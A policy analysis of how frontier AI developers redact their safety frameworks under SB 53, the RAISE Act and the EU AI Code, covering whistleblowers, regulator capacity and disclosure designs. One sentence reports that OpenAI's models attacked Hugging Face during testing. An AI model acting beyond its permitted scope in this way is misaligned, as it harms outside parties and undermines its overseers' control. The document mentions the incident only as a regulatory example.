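SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and a developer cannot override these protections by contract or company policy. A confidentiality agreement therefore does not prevent a protected report, even one that reveals withheld text.

An unnecessary redaction would violate SB 53, so an engineer who reasonably believed that a redaction met none of the permitted grounds could report it. The strongest reports would probably be about a company failing to follow its own redacted rules. For example, if a redacted passage required two people to approve any copy of the model weights, an engineer could show the Attorney General that passage and a record of one person approving a copy alone.

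SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove than in an ordinary employment dispute. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. They must normally share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

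These protections do not cover giving withheld text to a journalist. The Attorney General's annual report on employee disclosures, due from 2027, will give the public some information, but it must be anonymised and cannot include trade secrets or details that would compromise security. It might show that several employees had complained about redactions, but not which companies they worked for.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but it leaves in place the protections in New York's general labour law for employees, former employees and contractors who report suspected breaches of the law to a public body. In Illinois, the version of SB 315 that passed the Senate largely copied California's protections and added the state's emergency management agency to the list of officials employees could approach, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

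The EU's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if the person wishes. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation, including contractors and former workers. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. In those cases, a person may reveal a trade secret if they reasonably believe it is necessary to expose the breach.

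But the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and many frontier developers have most of their staff in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could report through the AI Office's channel but might be unable to enforce European protections against an American employer. Since the AI Office should already have access to the full versions of signatories' frameworks, a report would be most useful if it showed that a company does not follow its framework, or that it keeps important rules in internal documents it has not sent to the Office.

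### Sharing between regulators

The AI Office is the only regulator with a routine right to see full frameworks. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and no such agreement with California or New York is known. If the AI Office noticed that a developer's full framework contradicted the one posted for SB 53, then without an agreement it would need the developer's permission to send the confidential text to California regulators. A developer at risk of a penalty would have little reason to give it.

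The Commission can share withheld text more easily within the EU's own system. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer when needed for the panel's work. Panel members could help the AI Office judge a biological threshold that its own staff lacked the expertise to assess, but they must keep what they read confidential, including the threshold and the reasons for it.

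The American laws allow officials to share some documents, but none of their sharing clauses mentions withheld framework text:

| | What officials may pass on | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports and employee reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" |
| New York | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | "Other governmental entities" |
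| Illinois | Incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies" |

In California, a withheld passage is most likely to reach another authority through an employee's report. The Attorney General could forward the report to a federal agency after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It is less clear whether the Attorney General could send it to New York, because "appropriate state agencies" may mean only California agencies.

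New York's wording is the widest and could cover other states or the AI Office. DIGIT may consider trade secrets and security before sending a document but does not have to. Reports it shares stay exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but that exemption does not bind authorities elsewhere, which would apply their own disclosure rules to their copies. For example, if DIGIT sent the AI Office a summary of internal-use risks, the Commission would hold it, and anyone in the EU could request it under Regulation 1049/2001.

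## Whether a regulator's private reading can replace publication

A regulator can stand in for the public only if it has the full version of a framework, understands it and acts on it. California does not have the full version. The AI Office should have it from every signatory whose models pose systemic risk, but its safety unit has less than half the staff that the Code's drafters recommended. There is also no public sign that the Office's reading has changed any framework.

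The case for showing the full version only to a regulator needs five premises:

1. The regulator receives text that the public does not.
2. It has the expertise to judge that text.
3. It will act on what it finds.
4. Developers write more candidly when only a regulator will read the result.
5. Publication would do harm that private submission avoids.

If all five are true, officials would get a franker document than the public could, and attackers and competitors would get nothing. The argument works even if the regulator is imperfect, because few members of the public will read a framework, and those who do cannot demand a company's records or fine it.

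### Whether the regulator receives more than the public

In California, a regulator's private reading does not replace publication, because developers keep the text they redact instead of submitting it to the regulator. The argument that private reading is enough could be a reason to change SB 53, but it cannot justify the redactions developers make under the current law. New York will be in the same position unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring developers to submit full versions.

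Signatories to the EU Code must show the AI Office everything in their frameworks, but a developer can leave a detail out of its framework altogether, in which case the AI Office learns no more from it than the public does. The AI Office can then demand the detail and, according to Mondaq, evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. Researchers and journalists have neither power. The AI Office's advantage over the public therefore depends at least as much on the questions it asks as on the frameworks it receives.

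### Whether the AI Office can judge the text

In a July 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also wanted much higher pay and head-hunting, both of which the UK's AI Security Institute has used to hire from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

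The AI Office's safety unit now has about 40 people. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had over 40, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 in late July, and the New York Times put it at about 40 in September (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

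The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027 across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which have 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Even if the safety unit got all of those posts, it would have only about 80 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

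The AI Office seems to have missed an earlier hiring target. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The total would have been about 160, well above the figure Virkkunen gave in 2026. At that time the office also had no lead scientific adviser, but Mätzler reports that it has since filled the post.

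The safety unit's forty staff are enough to read the frameworks. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, which leaves three to eight staff for each. Judging the frameworks takes much longer than reading them. An official needs to understand virology and have the test results to decide whether 60 percent on a virology test is a cautious threshold. Virkkunen described most of the unit's staff as technical, "particularly in cybersecurity", so the unit may be better at judging how a company protects its model weights. The same staff also have to handle Model Reports, incidents and formal requests.

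The drafters also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI, because staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. If a developer predicts in its framework that its models will reach the next biological tier in 2029, the office may therefore have nobody free to check whether 2027 is more likely. The drafters expected hundreds of models to pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years, which would increase the workload unless the Commission narrows the rules.

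Outside readers could take on some of this work if they had the text. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) estimate that thousands of people are willing to help evaluate AI risks, and they expect such a large and varied group to notice problems that a developer's own staff miss. Outside readers could also notice problems that a small regulator misses. No other authority is likely to correct the AI Office's mistakes, because it alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

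The AI Office can probably tell whether a framework has the required parts and compare it with other companies' frameworks. It is less likely to be able to check the science behind every threshold.

### Whether regulators act on what they learn

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler reports that it also set up a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. So far, no fine or finding of a breach against a model developer is publicly known. Four months is too short to treat that as a failure, but nobody has yet seen the AI Office enforce anything in a framework.

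Prović (2025) warned in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's success would depend on political will as well as capacity. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has since complained that enforcement of the AI Act is "not on the level" he would like. Uuk cites that complaint and the New York Times's finding that fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation.

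The AI Office may also lack the power to act on some of what it reads. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If OpenAI's full framework contained a strict rule about isolating test environments, the AI Office could have noticed the breach and still had no clear basis for a penalty.

Private reading also makes it hard to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. If a developer set a reckless threshold, the public would not learn whether the AI Office had persuaded it to lower the threshold or had overlooked the problem. The AI Office could partly solve this by publishing totals. Without revealing any secrets, it might report that it had read eleven frameworks, found four without a proper justification for their thresholds, and obtained new text from three of those developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*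 (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office did brief the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work on 16 November. The forum's two elected co-chairs come from a civil society group and a company, so a few outsiders now hear something about enforcement.

California's public record is shorter and includes no penalty under SB 53. In 2026 the state passed two laws on AI audits and defended its training-data law against xAI, but none of this required it to read the withheld part of a framework. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so the public has no official account of what it has done with the information it receives.

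Publication does not guarantee action either. xAI's draft thresholds were public, but when Grok 4 exceeded them, readers could only criticise the company. A regulator with good information and the will to use it would be a stronger check than public criticism. The European record does not yet show whether the AI Office is such a regulator.

### Whether confidentiality makes developers more candid

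No known study has examined whether developers write more frankly for a regulator than for the public. Comparing the full and published versions would provide the best evidence, but only the AI Office can do that. OpenAI has written a longer framework for the AI Office, though it is not necessarily franker than the public one.

Aviation offers some support for showing frameworks only to a regulator. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reports. Pilots can admit to a mistake without seeing their names in the press. But NASA, which reads the reports, does not punish pilots, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The AI Office reads frameworks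 and can also fine the companies that wrote them, so companies would still have a reason to write cautiously even if the public could not see their frameworks.

Privacy might also make a company more candid about some parts of a framework than others. A company might be franker in private about when it expects its next dangerous model, since competitors could use the date. It might also be more willing to record its own breaches if they would not become headlines. Privacy seems less likely to produce a more honest safety threshold. A developer that fears being held to a strict promise has the same reason to avoid making it to a regulator, and it has less reason to make one if customers won't see it.

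### Whether publication does harm that private submission avoids

Some details, such as weapons-test questions, are dangerous to publish, but that justifies removing only those details, not withholding the whole framework. Bommasani and colleagues think developers can describe the general risks of their models without weakening security, especially risks that other models have already shown. For specific vulnerabilities, they would first warn the companies that can fix them.

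They take a similar approach to commercial secrets. Publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and it can send more sensitive material to the government, provided the government keeps it secure. Submitting a document privately instead of publishing it reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but also creates another copy that could be stolen. A regulator's files would be an attractive target for spies if they held every developer's security rules.

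Bommasani and colleagues also believe that the AI industry's norms are so immature that companies could publish more with little or no loss of security or competitive advantage. That seems right for much of what current frameworks leave out, such as the level of risk a company will accept. It is less convincing when a developer withholds only one dangerous detail.

### What public readers add

Citizens, journalists and researchers are often the first to notice the harm a technology does. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that policy often favour public disclosure, especially since governments have limited resources. They accept that disclosure only to an agency or an accredited auditor may sometimes be appropriate. The AI Policy Watchtower, run by the nonprofit The Midas Project, is an example of this outside scrutiny. It logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced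 ones. Zhu describes it as the closest existing effort to the study of silent revisions. Neither the Watchtower nor that study could exist if only regulators had the frameworks.

The second benefit is competition over safety. If companies publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that does less than its rivals will stand out. Bommasani and colleagues call the result a "race to the top". For example, if three developers promise to let outside experts test every new model and a fourth promises nothing, customers and the fourth developer's own engineers could ask it why.

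The AI Office could also make this comparison if it read every full version. The Code requires each framework to be "state-of-the-art", so officials could tell the fourth developer that its framework no longer meets the standard its rivals have set. They could also compare secret details that customers cannot see. But customers would not know which company had fallen behind, so they could not respond by switching to a competitor.

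Publication could also start a race to the bottom, because a developer that learns its rivals have promised less may decide to do the same. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are often indirect and hard to measure. A race to the top is a reasonable prediction, but it has not yet been observed as an effect of publishing frameworks.

Bommasani and colleagues also address the criticism that disclosure can become "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else improves. A long framework with no firm promises could be an example. They reply that publication makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists and researchers can all use the information, but they add that someone must have a plan for analysing and acting on it. The same warning applies to a regulator's private reading, since a company could tell the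 public that the AI Office has its full framework even if nobody there has studied it closely.

### What developers and industry groups want

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to publish their frameworks, with sensitive information redacted, and in September it endorsed SB 53. It argued that without such a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic has an interest in the law, because it had already published a framework and its rivals would have to do the same. Even so, its support weakens the claim that frontier developers can't publish their commitments and remain competitive.

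In August 2025, during the debate over SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI said this would avoid conflicting regulations. It could also have replaced a duty to publish with a duty to show documents to officials in Brussels or Washington, because the Code requires a public summary at most. The final law did not include the general exemption OpenAI requested.

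Other industry objections concern the burden of the rules more than secrecy. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association's European office called the final Code overly prescriptive. Publication adds little to that burden, because a developer that has written a framework for the AI Office can post it with almost no work beyond deciding what to redact.

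Andrews reports that a group of members of the European Parliament, including Voss, accused the Commission of allowing elements on public transparency to be removed from the Code at the last minute. They also complained that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI asks for later versions of the Code to give more guidance on what developers should publish about their models. It expects greater openness to encourage independent evaluations and so make models safer.

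### The accident plans of American chemical plants

In the late 1990s the United States faced a similar choice over chemical plants' accident plans. The Clean Air Act required thousands of plants to send them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by June 1999. Each plan had to include a worst-case scenario, such as the sudden release of everything in the plant's largest tank of chlorine, and estimate how far the gas could travel and how many people lived within that distance.

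The EPA had intended to put the plans on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search the scenarios to find the plant where an attack would kill the most people. Supporters of publication replied that residents needed to know what hazards they lived near, and that publicity would push companies to store smaller amounts or use safer chemicals.

In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. It exempted chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios from the Freedom of Information Act while the government weighed the risks and wrote rules for access. It also required most plants to hold a public meeting to explain the danger to local people. The final rules, issued in August 2000, set up at least 50 supervised reading rooms around the country. Visitors had to show identification and could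 take notes but not make copies. Each person could read the scenarios of ten plants a month, plus those of any plant whose worst accident could reach their home or workplace.

The rest of each plan was still open to the public. The table matches its parts with the closest parts of a safety framework.

| Part of the accident plan | Access under the 2000 rules | Closest part of a safety framework |
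|---|---|---|
| Five-year accident history | Open | Record of breaches |
| Measures to prevent accidents | Open | Thresholds, safeguards and rules for release |
| Emergency response | Open | Incident response |
| Worst-case and other release scenarios | Reading rooms | Weapons-test questions and known weaknesses of filters |

The most useful lesson is that Congress restricted only one part of the document. It also treated easy copying and searching as a danger in itself. A terrorist could learn little from one scenario on paper, but could use a national database to rank targets. A reading room for safety frameworks could likewise let researchers check a threshold against the test behind it without putting the test questions online. A limit of ten documents a month would hardly slow anyone down, since there are only 5 to 15 developers to cover.

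The EPA also had every plan in full, including any parts withheld from the public. California does not have the withheld text and would have to collect it before deciding who may read it.

Other features of the chemical rules do not transfer to AI. A chlorine leak threatens a known area, so the rules could give its residents extra access. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could harm people anywhere, so no group has an obvious special right to read. Chemical worst-case scenarios also use common measures of distance and population, while two AI developers may define their biological thresholds with entirely different tests. A visitor's notes are also riskier for AI, because a good test question about weapons might help someone build one, whereas knowing that a gas cloud could travel fourteen miles does not help anyone release it. A reading room for test questions would probably have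 to admit only vetted experts.

The arrangement also became more secretive after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the EPA took the rest of the plans off its website, though the 1999 law had not required that. A government that agrees to withhold one part of a document may withhold more after a crisis.

### Designs between secrecy and full publication

#### Filing the full version with every regulator

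California could require developers to send the state the same full version they show the AI Office, and New York might do so by rule. The Attorney General could then read a redacted passage and decide whether the developer had a valid reason to remove it.

More copies would mean more chances of a leak, though officials could reduce that risk by inspecting frameworks on the developer's premises or through a secure portal, as the Code seems to allow. Each state would also need people who could understand the text, and a small state office will probably struggle to hire them if the AI Office does. Filing would not stop developers from leaving information out of their frameworks, and might encourage them to do so.

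#### Approval of redactions

A regulator could also review redactions before publication. The developer would submit the full version with its proposed cuts marked, and the regulator would accept or reject each one. Readers would then know that someone other than the developer had judged each cut necessary.

The regulator may approve nearly every redaction. An official who allows a harmful detail to be published may face blame for years, but will probably never hear about an unnecessary redaction. The Oregon agency that receives drug makers' price reports had the power to publish trade secrets in the public interest but never used it. Review also takes time, and a two-month review of each edition of Anthropic's compliance framework would have left the public reading an outdated text for months at a time. A regulator could avoid the delay by letting developers publish first, then checking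 a sample of the redactions and penalizing unjustified ones.

#### Delayed publication

Some information needs to stay secret only for a time. A developer could publish its forecast for a model once the model is on sale, and a filter's weakness once the weakness is fixed. The Code already limits how long a related kind of information can be withheld. When an independent evaluator finds a flaw in a model, a signatory's disclosure procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

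A similar rule for frameworks would let outsiders judge old forecasts and check whether past redactions were justified. It might also discourage weak excuses for redacting, because the developer would know that readers would eventually see the redacted text. But late disclosure cannot help anyone object to a release that has already happened. Some text, such as a recipe for a pathogen, would never become safe to publish. The developer would also have a reason to say that a flaw still needed fixing, so an outsider would have to decide when the delay should end. And if text stayed secret for more than five years, the rule would have to require the developer to retain it for longer than SB 53 does.

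#### A mandatory list of changes

Zhu's proposed duty to list every material change to a framework, with its direction, would be a small burden on developers. The evidence suggests a list is more useful than a long explanation. Among the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, those whose accounts had more separate items tended to have fewer silent changes (a rank correlation of −0.58). The correlation with the account's length was weaker (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to settle the question, but the result is plausible because a reader can check a list item by item.

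The duty could also cover withheld text. A developer could report that copying model weights now requires fewer approvals, without revealing that the number had fallen from two to one. The public would learn that a secret rule had become weaker, which the California and New York laws do not clearly guarantee.

A developer could still describe a weakening as a clarification, or mark hundreds of trivial changes so that readers miss the important ones. Zhu found that even a marked-up copy of one Anthropic revision did not show the direction of two of its five material changes. Outsiders can catch a false entry about published text by comparing the editions, but checking an entry about withheld text requires the full versions. The AI Office receives every update from signatories, so it could check their lists now and, as Zhu points out, count the changes each company had failed to announce. Publishing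 those counts would help the public see which developers to trust least, without disclosing the frameworks' text.
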